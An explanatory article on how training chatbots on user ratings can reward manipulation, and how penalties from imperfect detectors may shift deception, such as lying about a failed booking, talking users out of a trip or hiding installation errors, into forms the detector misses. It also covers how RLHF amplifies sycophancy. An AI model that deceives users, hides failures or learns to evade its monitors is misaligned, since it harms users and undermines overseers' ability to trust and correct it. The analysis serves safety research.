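# When training on user ratings penalises only the manipulation it can detect

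## How user ratings train a chatbot, and what a correction to them does

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then on judgements of its replies, so that it answers in ways people find useful. Paid annotators have supplied most of those judgements, but users also supply them, for example by giving a thumbs-up or a heart, or by continuing to talk. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why developers are increasingly interested in user ratings. The ratings cost nothing to collect, they measure the satisfaction that a company already wants to raise, and they could let a chatbot adapt to each person.

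A good rating shows that a user was pleased, and one way to please a user is to mislead them. A developer who sees this happening can correct the ratings, for example by lowering the rating of every reply that looks deceptive. Training on the corrected ratings may make the chatbot honest, or it may only stop the chatbot from misleading users in the ways the developer can recognise, while it continues to mislead them in others.

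### The training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard family of methods for training a model on ratings. It treats the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over possible replies to each prompt. The *reward* is a number that scores a reply, and training makes higher-scoring replies more likely. *Definitions*, the glossary of an online textbook called the RLHF Book, uses both terms in roughly these senses. When the ratings come from users, the reward is those ratings plus any correction the developer applies.

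Williams and colleagues use a simple version of the loop. In each round, the developer collects conversations between users and the current policy and scores each one by the user's feedback. The top sixteenth become good examples and the bottom sixteenth bad ones. An update then makes the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely, and the next round uses the updated policy. The update rule, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits this data because it needs only a good or bad label for each reply, whereas older methods need a choice between two replies to the same prompt.

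The training loop doesn't record why a user liked a reply. Suppose the *base policy*, the policy before any training on these ratings, misleads users in one conversation out of a hundred, and those conversations earn high ratings. They will then make up more than a hundredth of the good examples, and the next policy will mislead users somewhat more often. After enough rounds, misleading users becomes the usual behaviour, without any planning by the model.

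Because the replies come from the policy under training, the loop is *on-policy*. *Off-policy* training uses replies from another model or an older version of the same one. The difference matters for manipulation because an on-policy loop shows users each new habit straight away and reinforces whatever has just begun to work, while an off-policy loop can reward only the tricks already in its data. Fresh data also make training more effective in general. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. In one live comparison, training on prompts from the latest model's traffic raised the depth of user engagement by 10.6% relative to prompts from earlier versions' traffic.

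Many developers put one more step between rating and reward. They train a separate *reward model* to predict what people will approve of, and the policy then maximises the prediction. A policy that does only this may exploit the reward model's errors, which is why, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, RLHF typically adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Training then maximises

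$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the replies that the new policy gives. If the reference policy gives a certain reply once in a hundred times and the new policy always gives it, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. For a reply that was once in ten thousand it is about 9.2. So the KL penalty makes unfamiliar behaviour expensive, but it has no view on whether the behaviour is honest. If the reference policy already flatters people, flattery costs nothing.

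### Why users are easier to game than annotators

In one case from an experiment that Williams and colleagues ran with simulated users, a user asks an assistant to book a flight. The booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The assistant can admit the error, claim that the booking went through, or talk the user out of the trip, for example by questioning whether the destination is worth visiting in this weather. Users who hear about an error tend to give a poor rating, even though the error is not the assistant's fault.

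The user here rates a reply after seeing only part of what the assistant did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) point out in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that this is normal for anyone rating an assistant that searches the web or runs software in the background. In their example, an assistant installs software and can suppress the error messages. If users take a screen without errors as a sign of success, training on their ratings rewards the assistant for hiding errors, because the reward depends on how well the work appears to have gone.

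The user also rates too early, at the end of the chat, before discovering, for example, that there is no seat on the plane. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem with a shopping assistant that could see the products' features and a customer, played by a language model, who could not. The study scored real benefit as −1 if the customer bought a product that lacked the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid if they bought a suitable one. As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose steadily while real benefit fell below zero.

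Annotators can have both handicaps. A developer can reduce them by showing annotators the assistant's full log or giving them time to check, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can still be exploited. In their account, users differ from annotators because the model usually has some information about the user and none about the annotator. A trick used on unknown annotators raises ratings only if it works on average. A user's history, tone and perhaps stored profile can indicate whether a trick will work on that user, so training can teach the model to mislead susceptible users and behave well with everyone else. Annotators who rate their own chats with the model are an exception, because those chats contain information about them too.

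User ratings also have more ordinary faults. The signal can be almost anything users do. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) mentions thumbs ratings, the mood of the next message and whether the person returns the next day, and uses heart reactions. At Meta, Nie and colleagues built models to predict such signals and judged the models unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the assistant asked a clarifying question and gave it to the final answer, so the predictor favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments cluster, and this rewarded *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with or praising users beyond what the facts support. The team kept the predictors for "thumbs up" and "continues the chat" as extra scores for choosing training examples, and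 relied mainly on annotators for the reward. They report these biases without figures, but they observed them in real traffic, and none of the biases depends on users being especially gullible.

### Manipulation, persuasion and gaming

The narrow working definition of *manipulation* here is influencing a user by deception, omission or pressure in a way that raises the rating without serving the user. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds no consensus on the term and sorts existing definitions by four ingredients: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, intends to influence them, does so covertly, and causes harm. The working definition relies mainly on incentive and harm. It leaves out intent because the loop described above can produce a misleading habit whether or not the model has anything that amounts to a plan.

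Philosophers disagree about where manipulation ends and legitimate persuasion begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and each has difficulty with some cases. Defining manipulation as hidden influence excludes nagging and guilt trips, which the target will almost certainly notice. More patients agree to an operation when a surgeon truthfully says that 90% survive it than when the surgeon says that 10% die, and there is no settled view on whether choosing the first wording manipulates them.

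Talking the user out of the flight falls on this disputed line. A friend might say the same words about the weather for the user's own good. The assistant's remark is manipulative because it replaces an error message the user would want to know about, and because it earns a better rating than the truth would. A judge who reads only the remark doesn't know either of these facts.

Williams and colleagues use the term *feedback gaming* for getting positive feedback by harmful means. They chose it over the older term *feedback tampering*, which *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) applies to an agent that influences how its own reward function is trained or updated. Gaming exploits a weakness the rater already has, whereas tampering changes the rater. An assistant that hides a failed booking is gaming the user. One that makes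 a user dependent on its approval over months would be tampering, and the user might then reward behaviour they would once have rejected. *REALab* (2020) treats the risk of tampering as general, on the ground that any feedback mechanism can be influenced. Williams and colleagues concede that the mathematics often allows either description. The distinction still affects the remedy, because telling a deceived user about the error should repair the rating, but a user whose preferences have shifted may know everything and still click thumbs-up.

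### Goodhart's law and the corrected rating

The general principle behind these failures is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the severity of the damage depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. When such gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further can harm the goal; otherwise the extra effort may merely be useless.

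Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, of which two matter most for ratings. In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Meta's twelfth version looks like a case of this. On user traffic, the reward model scored its replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the 50–65% typical of successful versions, yet in a live test the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Engagement, the measure that exposed the failure, is itself only a proxy for what is good for users. In the *adversarial* variant, an agent with goals of its own games the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the equivalent in RLHF as a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and judged the models of that time too weak for it.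 Training can also select replies that game the measure when the policy has no goals of its own.

A correction replaces the user rating with a measure that also depends on a *detector*, which is anything that flags replies as manipulative or deceptive during training. The detector can be a person, another model, or a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activity. The developer can subtract a penalty from a flagged reply's rating, which discourages the reply, or use a *veto*, which removes the flagged conversation from the training data so that the reply is neither rewarded nor discouraged.

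Suppose the detector in the booking case can recognise only false claims. It catches the assistant that announces a successful booking but misses the one that talks the user out of the trip, because a remark about bad weather may well be true. A large enough penalty ranks the false claim below both admitting the error and discouraging the trip. If users rate gentle discouragement above bad news, discouragement then earns the highest corrected reward. If they rate the admission at least as highly, the detector is good enough even though it misses discouragement. And if the assistant never tries discouragement during training, the training can't reinforce it.

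*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) warned that developers who watch for bad behaviour and penalise what they find may fix the most noticeable problems but leave the root cause and the subtler cases alone. In the booking case, the root cause is that users mark down honest reports of failure, and penalising lies does not change that.

### Where training settles

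An *equilibrium* here is a policy that further training on the same corrected ratings no longer changes. The idea is close to one in *Performative Prediction* (2020), a study of models whose outputs alter the data they later learn from. In that study, a model is stable if it is already the best one for the data it brings about, so retraining does not change it. A stable model may not exist, and retraining may not reach one if it does. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) gives a more hopeful result. If part of what the model learns to predict does not depend on the model, such as an item's real quality, then suitably regularised retraining converges to the direction of that part, however strongly the model influences the data.

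This should not reassure us about chatbots. Hardt's theorem concerns prediction, and even if it applies by analogy, a stable signal may be the wrong one to learn from. Users' dislike of error messages is also independent of the model, so a policy could learn to avoid those messages just as stably as it could learn to give good service.

The overseers may still be dissatisfied at equilibrium. They may notice that bookings have dropped, look into the conversations and add a second detector for discouragement. That changes the reward, so the old policy is no longer an equilibrium, and a new round of training starts from that policy. The new round might end in honesty or in a fourth reply that nobody has thought of, such as asking the user for one more travel detail and never mentioning the tool.

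### Moving the target and surviving the correction

In principle, a developer could use the ratings and the detector to work out, before any training, whether a correction changes which reply earns the most reward. Only tests on the trained policy can establish whether a disposition to manipulate survives the correction, so that the model still tends to mislead or pressure users wherever doing so increases its reward and the detector can't catch it.

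A correction can also change what training rewards without leaving some of the manipulation in place. Liang and colleagues changed the ratings in their shopping experiment by letting the simulated customer learn how the purchase would turn out before rating the chat. The customer's real benefit then rose during training and ended above zero. When a customer wanted an 8K television and none of the three on offer had that resolution, a model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while a model trained on the later ratings said that none did. Models trained on the later ratings also did better on general tests of truthfulness and sycophancy that they had not been trained for, which suggests that more than their sales tactics had changed. However, this correction worked by informing the rater, and did not involve a detector that could miss some kinds of manipulation.

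The booking case is harder to interpret. An assistant that talks users out of flights after a correction may have first learned to hide errors by lying, then switched methods when lying was no longer rewarded. But if the developer applied the correction from the first round, the assistant might never have lied. It would have learned only to discourage users, because the ratings favoured that, and the habit would come from training under the correction rather than from an earlier disposition. The transcripts could be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, someone would have to test the assistant where discouragement cannot work and the detector is absent, and see whether it claims that the booking went through.

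## What a penalty on flagged replies changes in the optimum

A short formula gives the policy that training would reach if it fully maximised its objective, which real training only approaches. The objective is the KL-penalised reward given earlier, here with the base policy as the reference. Dividing 1 by the KL penalty's weight λ gives the *tilt strength* β, which measures how strongly training favours high-reward replies over the base policy. A light KL penalty therefore means a high β. (Some papers use β for λ itself, which reverses the meaning of "small β".)

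### The odds between two replies

Take a prompt with an honest reply $h$ and a manipulative reply $u$, and suppose training moves a sliver of probability from $h$ to $u$. Per unit moved, the average reward changes by $r(u) - r(h)$. The KL penalty changes by $1/\beta$ times the difference between $\log(\pi(u)/\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(u))$ and $\log(\pi(h)/\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(h))$. At the best policy no such move brings a gain in either direction, so the two amounts are equal. Rearranging gives the odds between the replies:

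$$\frac{\pi^*(u)}{\pi^*(h)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(h)}\; e^{\beta\,(r(u) - r(h))}$$

The same balance holds for every pair of replies, so the optimal policy is proportional to base probability times $e^{\beta r}$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $Z$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this formula with a Lagrange multiplier, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that the optimum is unique. The formula is much older than chatbots. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered what control theory and reinforcement learning already had.

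If the detector flags neither $h$ nor $u$, subtracting a penalty $c$ from the rating of every flagged reply doesn't change the odds between $h$ and $u$. It multiplies a flagged reply's odds against each of them by $e^{-\beta c}$. The probability that the flagged reply loses goes to all the unflagged replies in proportion to what they already had, so the probabilities of honesty and unflagged manipulation grow by the same factor. An unlimited penalty, which removes flagged replies altogether, also leaves the odds between $h$ and $u$ unchanged, as does a veto, which doesn't affect the ratings of the other replies.

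### The booking case in numbers

These invented numbers illustrate the formula. When a booking fails, the base policy admits the error 90% of the time, lies about it 5% of the time and steers the user away from the trip 5% of the time. Users rate these replies 3, 8 and 6. The detector flags only the lie, and the developer subtracts 6 from the lie's rating, which leaves it at 2.

| Tilt strength | Penalty on the lie | Admit | Lie | Steer away | All manipulation |
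|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | none | 90% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| β = 0.5 | none | 51.9% | 35.1% | 12.9% | 48.1% |
| β = 0.5 | 6 | 78.0% | 2.6% | 19.4% | 22.0% |
| β = 1 | none | 9.7% | 79.6% | 10.8% | 90.3% |
| β = 1 | 6 | 46.8% | 1.0% | 52.2% | 53.2% |
| β = 2 | none | 0.1% | 98.1% | 1.8% | 99.9% |
| β = 2 | 6 | 4.3% | under 0.1% | 95.7% | 95.7% |

At β = 1 the penalty nearly eliminates the lie. Admitting the error and steering away each become about 4.9 times as common, so steering remains 1.12 times as likely as admitting the error. The lie falls from 80% to 1% while steering rises from 11% to 52%, so counting only one of them gives a misleading picture of the penalty's effect. Total manipulation falls from 90% to 53%, so the penalty does real good even though the detector misses steering.

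The penalty helps less when training is stronger. At β = 2 it lowers total manipulation only from 99.9% to 95.7%, because steering is 22 times as common as admission with or without the penalty. A larger penalty would not help, since even removing the lie completely at β = 1 gives 47.3% admission and 52.7% steering, almost the same as a penalty of 6. A penalty of 1 is too small, because the lie still has the highest rating and makes up 59% of replies. In experiments on reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developer did not intend), *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) likewise reports that light, infrequent penalties did not reduce the hacking.

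Steering becomes more likely than admission when β exceeds about 0.96, which is the logarithm of 18 (the base odds in favour of admission) divided by 3 (the gap in ratings). This threshold is higher when the manipulative reply is rarer under the base policy. If the base policy steered users away only once in a million replies, β would have to reach about 4.6.

Repeated training can have the same effect as a larger β. Suppose the developer trains to the optimum, takes the result as the new reference policy and trains again on the same corrected ratings. Each round multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta(r(u)-r(h))}$ again, so three rounds at β = 1 have the effect of one round at β = 3, and steering reaches 99.8%. The optimum in the table is an equilibrium if the reference stays fixed, but if the developer updates the reference each round, the policy keeps shifting until nearly all its probability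 is on the reply with the highest corrected rating.

Writers on AI alignment described this pattern in words before these derivations. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, gives the example of programmers who penalise an AI for giving people heroin to make them happy, then have to add penalties for cocaine, new drugs, paying humans to administer the drugs, and so on. The page limits the prediction to systems that search a space of options too rich for anyone to list the bad ones. A commenter objects that nobody is likely to build a system that maximises one thing minus an ad hoc penalty, because the design "looks totally doomed", but researchers now propose and test such penalties. On Arbital's account, the replacement should be very similar to the blocked option, whereas similarity plays no part in the formula. Steering users away replaces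 lying about a booking because it has the next-highest rating, even though the two are not much alike.

### Which replies the penalty has to reach

Stronger training favours honesty only if every manipulative reply that users rate above the honest one ends up scoring below it. In the booking case, a further penalty of 4 on steering would bring its rating down to 2. Admission would then reach 96% at β = 1 and 98.5% at β = 2, and strong training would become an advantage. The developer could also raise the rating of the honest reply, as Liang and colleagues in effect did by letting customers find out what they had bought.

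A detector's true positive rate, the share of manipulative replies it catches, is not enough to determine whether it meets this condition. For example, two detectors could each catch half of the base policy's manipulative replies, with a penalty of 12 for each reply caught. The first catches a random half of all lies and of all attempts at steering, so the average penalty on each kind of reply is 6. The second catches every lie and no steering. At β = 1, the optimum is 98% admission with the first detector but only 47% with the second.

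In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish a checker's random errors, which are equally likely for any two replies of the same true quality, from systematic errors, which a model can learn to trigger or avoid. They trained models on arithmetic with a checker that made errors of each kind. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like text with arbitrary answers, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy could collapse this way even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first. A checker that accepts a wrong answer is like a detector that misses a manipulative reply, although arithmetic has a definite right answer and conversation often does not.

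Training also changes the true positive rate. The lie-only detector catches half of the manipulative replies from the base policy, but after training at β = 1 with a penalty of 6 it catches under 2%, because almost all the remaining manipulation is steering. A developer who measured the true positive rate only before training would miss this drop.

False alarms make the penalty favour steering. If the detector also flags a tenth of honest admissions, the penalty of 6 lowers the reward for an admission by 0.6 on average, and the odds of steering rather than admitting rise from 1.12 to 2.03. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, note that random errors scale the training signal by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. That difference is negative whenever the detector misses all steering and flags any honest replies.

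### Where the formula can fail

The derivation lets the probability of each reply change independently. In a neural network, an update that makes one reply less likely also changes the probabilities of many others. Penalising invented bookings could make an assistant more candid in general, so that steering declines too. It could also teach the assistant to avoid only what the detector recognises. For example, in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) penalised a model for one trick in a coding task, and it came to use an unflagged trick in about 26% of attempts.

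Networks may also be unable to represent the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that in this case strong training tends to collapse onto a few replies instead of approaching the formula's distribution. The percentages in the table are therefore less reliable than the direction of the changes, and even the direction depends on how the network generalises.

### When training increases agreement

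Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply the same formula to one form of sycophancy: agreeing with a false belief that the user states or implies. Their first theorem covers any behaviour. Let $g$ be 1 for replies that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\!\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)$$

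The covariance is positive when replies with the behaviour have a higher average $e^{\beta r}$ than replies without it. Under the optimal policy, the average of $g$ is the base policy's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$ divided by $Z$, where $Z$ is the base policy's average of $e^{\beta r}$. Subtracting the base policy's average of $g$ shows that the change in the average is the covariance divided by $Z$.

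For a yes-or-no behaviour with base rate $p$, the right-hand side becomes $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among replies with and without the behaviour. In the uncorrected booking case at β = 1, manipulation has $p$ = 0.1, $m_1$ is about 1,692, $m_0$ about 20 and $Z$ about 187. The formula gives a rise of 80 points, from 10% to 90%, as in the table. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, moderate training adds little sycophancy to a model that almost never yields to a user's mistake.

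When β is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, and the direction of the change depends only on the *mean reward gap*, the average reward of agreeing replies minus the average reward of correcting ones. The gap is easy to measure, but it can give the wrong direction under strong training, where the highest-rated replies have the most influence. Suppose the developer in the booking case raises the penalty on the lie to 9. The two manipulative replies now have an average reward of 2.5, below the honest reply's 3, so very weak training reduces manipulation slightly. At β = 1, manipulation still reaches 53%, nearly all of it steering. Shapira and colleagues give the opposite example, in which weak training increases agreement but strong training reduces it, because a few corrections have very high rewards.

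### How raters' bias enters the reward

The reward model in their analysis learns from raters' choices between two replies. In the common Bradley–Terry model, raters choose $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that they choose $y$.

Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one directly affect the reward gap. Shapira and colleagues define the raters' bias on a prompt as the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing reply in these pairs. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, this bias equals the mean reward gap. Training can then turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the policy. For example, if raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in every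 such pair, the log-odds are 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 at β = 1 and by 7.6 at β = 5.

However, weak training can reduce agreement even when agreeing replies win most of their comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies win 60% of their comparisons, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1%. Agreeing replies still win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so weak training would make agreement less common.

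Real choices may not fit Bradley–Terry, and for that case the paper proves a weaker result. The gap is at least the bias minus $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting mixed comparisons and all the probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average error of 2 percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, this guarantees a positive gap only if the bias exceeds 0.22. The bias of the 60% raters above is large enough, but that of 55% raters is not. The whole analysis assumes unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation.

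### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues then ask how to stop training from increasing sycophancy while changing as little else as possible. Among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the base policy does, they look for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary optimum. There is exactly one, and a developer can obtain it by subtracting a penalty from every agreeing reply to a prompt that contains a false belief:

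$$c^*(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

If training would not have increased agreement on that prompt, the penalty is zero. Otherwise it is just large enough to return agreement to its base rate.

In the booking case, with a detector that recognises both lying and steering, the formula gives a penalty of about 4.4 at β = 1. This returns manipulation to its base rate of 10%, made up of 8.8% lying and 1.2% steering. The penalty is not meant to reduce manipulation below the base rate, however high that rate is. If the detector recognises only lies, no penalty can meet the constraint, because removing every lie still leaves steering at 53%.

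A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. The paper therefore also derives a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which holds agreement to its base rate on average. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a similar approach. They trained a linear probe, a simple kind of classifier, to find signs of sycophancy inside the reward model, and subtracted its score from the reward. Optimising several open models with the new reward reduced their sycophancy.

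Shapira and colleagues did not test their own penalty end to end. They think a reliable detector of agreement would make it fairly simple to lower sycophancy, but they leave open whether their minimal penalty keeps more of the other benefits of RLHF than cruder ones do. They also warn that the detector is the weak point, because users often imply their beliefs and a reply can endorse a belief through selective framing, which is hard to tell apart from neutrality. Any practical detector will make mistakes, and training against it risks exploiting the systematic ones. Under the odds formula, a soft endorsement that the detector classifies as neutral keeps its full advantage over an honest correction.

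Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution about simple detectors in *One Bias After Another*. They removed single linear directions from reward models' internal activity, which reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, but they class sycophancy among the biases that resist this treatment. In their view, correcting along one axis is prone to "redirect rather than remove" such a bias. Papadatos and Freedman penalise a direction instead of erasing it, so the two results do not contradict each other. Still, when measured sycophancy falls, some of it may have moved to where the probe does not detect it.

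### Do reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured how often the mean reward gap is positive. They took factual questions and either added a user's doubtful opinion, such as a belief that muscle turns into fat without exercise, or had the user challenge the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most prompts.

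The estimate is rough. The two instructions may have produced different styles as well as different answers, and the authors did not control for length or for how encouraging the replies sounded. In one of their example prompts, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, where agreement misleads nobody. The three reward models were small, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies often use larger private ones. However, Fein and colleagues found that sycophancy persists across five reward models, including one that led a standard ranking.

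A second experiment tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. It used *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes $N$ replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This involves no training, but raising $N$ favours high-reward replies much as raising β does, and the paper proves a matching covariance theorem for it. The authors split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one.

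This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, because the replies used to measure the gap came from a different model. It is weaker evidence about training, because best-of-N cannot show how a network generalises. The authors also found that a version of the starting model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the starting model itself. This fits the theory, but they compared only one pair of models.

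### Users who rate their own conversations

Raters may prefer agreement to truth because they find it kinder. They may also share the user's mistake and choose the reply that matches their own belief. Shapira and colleagues point out that this second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person holds whatever belief the prompt expresses, while an independent rater shares it only some of the time. They therefore conjecture, but did not test, that ratings from people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than ratings from independent people. If this is true, it applies to every thumbs-up a user gives in their own chat.

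Comparisons between existing datasets offer only indirect evidence. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often raters preferred the reply that validated the user more, minus how often they preferred the one that validated the user less. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own prompts. It was +3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where paid workers rated replies as though they had written the requests, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which used annotators from five countries.

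The conjecture predicts that order, but the order does not hold throughout the data. Over all claims, the margin was larger in HH-RLHF (10.6 points) than in Chatbot Arena (8.6), and much of the preference for validation was for validating claims that deserved it. The datasets also differ in their topics, the models that wrote the replies and the instructions to raters, any of which could explain the differences. A direct test would have the person who wrote the prompt and a stranger choose between the same pairs of replies, train a reward model on each set of choices, and compare the mean reward gaps.

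## Formal models of raters who see only part of the behaviour

The odds formula takes users' ratings as given. As the booking case showed, users may rate a hidden failure above an honest report because they see only part of what the assistant did. In a second explanation, from economics, the evaluation accurately measures part of an agent's work, but the agent has limited effort and neglects the rest. Both explanations have formal models, and some researchers conclude from the second that manipulation of the evaluation is unavoidable.

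### Value as the rater perceives it

Lang and colleagues separate what happens in a session from what the user sees of it. Let $\tau$ be the whole session, including commands that run in the background, and let $G(\tau)$ be its true value to the user. The user sees only an observation, such as a log, and forms a belief about which sessions could have produced it. The perceived value $G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau)$ is the average of $G$ under that belief. The true value $J(\pi)$ and perceived value $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$ are the averages of $G$ and $G_{\mathrm{obs}}$ over the sessions it produces. If users choose between sessions by perceived value, RLHF with unlimited data favours the policy with the highest $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$.

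Users can err in either direction, so the paper defines an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

$$E^+(\tau) = \max\left(0,\, G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau) - G(\tau)\right), \qquad E^-(\tau) = \max\left(0,\, G(\tau) - G_{\mathrm{obs}}(\tau)\right)$$

Bars over these symbols mark their averages under a policy. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its $\bar{E}^+$ and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ are both higher, so users overrate it more and it looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if its $\bar{E}^-$ and $J$ are both lower, so users underrate it less but get less from it. Neither definition requires intent. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser reviewing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

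The main theorem concerns a policy that is best by perceived value but not by true value. If each session always produces the same observation, this policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best by true value but not by perceived value. The proof is short. For any policy,

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi) = \bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi)$$

The first policy has a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the second, so the left-hand side is larger for it. The right-hand side must be larger too, so either $\bar{E}^+$ is higher or $\bar{E}^-$ is lower. A higher $\bar{E}^+$ together with the higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is deceptive inflation, and a lower $\bar{E}^-$ together with the lower $J$ is overjustification.

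The theorem does little more than classify what has gone wrong when perceived and true value favour different policies. It doesn't estimate how often they do or how much users lose. The same subtraction works for any other score, including a rating that a developer has corrected with a detector. A correction therefore replaces one set of over- and underestimates with another, possibly much smaller, set.

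### An installation with a hidden error

In the full version of the paper's software example, the assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs them. The drivers are worth 1 to the user. A successful CUDA installation adds 10, a failed one subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts another 1. The user sees only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, either the assistant never tried to install it or it tried, failed and hid the error. The user's *suspicion* is the probability they give to the second explanation.

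Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that suspicion is 50%. A visible failure leaves the user with −4. A hidden failure really leaves them with −5, but the silent log looks like an even chance of −5 and 1, which averages −2. Hiding errors therefore improves the look of each failure by 2, and the assistant that hides them has the highest perceived value:

| Policy | True value, 50% success | Perceived value, 50% suspicion | True value, 10% success | Perceived value, 90% suspicion |
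|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first setting, users overestimate the hiding policy by 1.5, which is deceptive inflation. Hiding gets higher ratings than openness as long as suspicion is below $5/(5+d)$, where $d$ is the extra loss from a hidden failure. This threshold is 83% when $d = 1$, but if suspicion were only 10%, $d$ would have to exceed 45 before openness was rated higher, because users can't penalise failures they don't suspect. Hiding is easier to discourage with a detector that reads the commands themselves. In the first setting, the detector's penalty multiplied by the share of hidden failures it catches only has to exceed 2.

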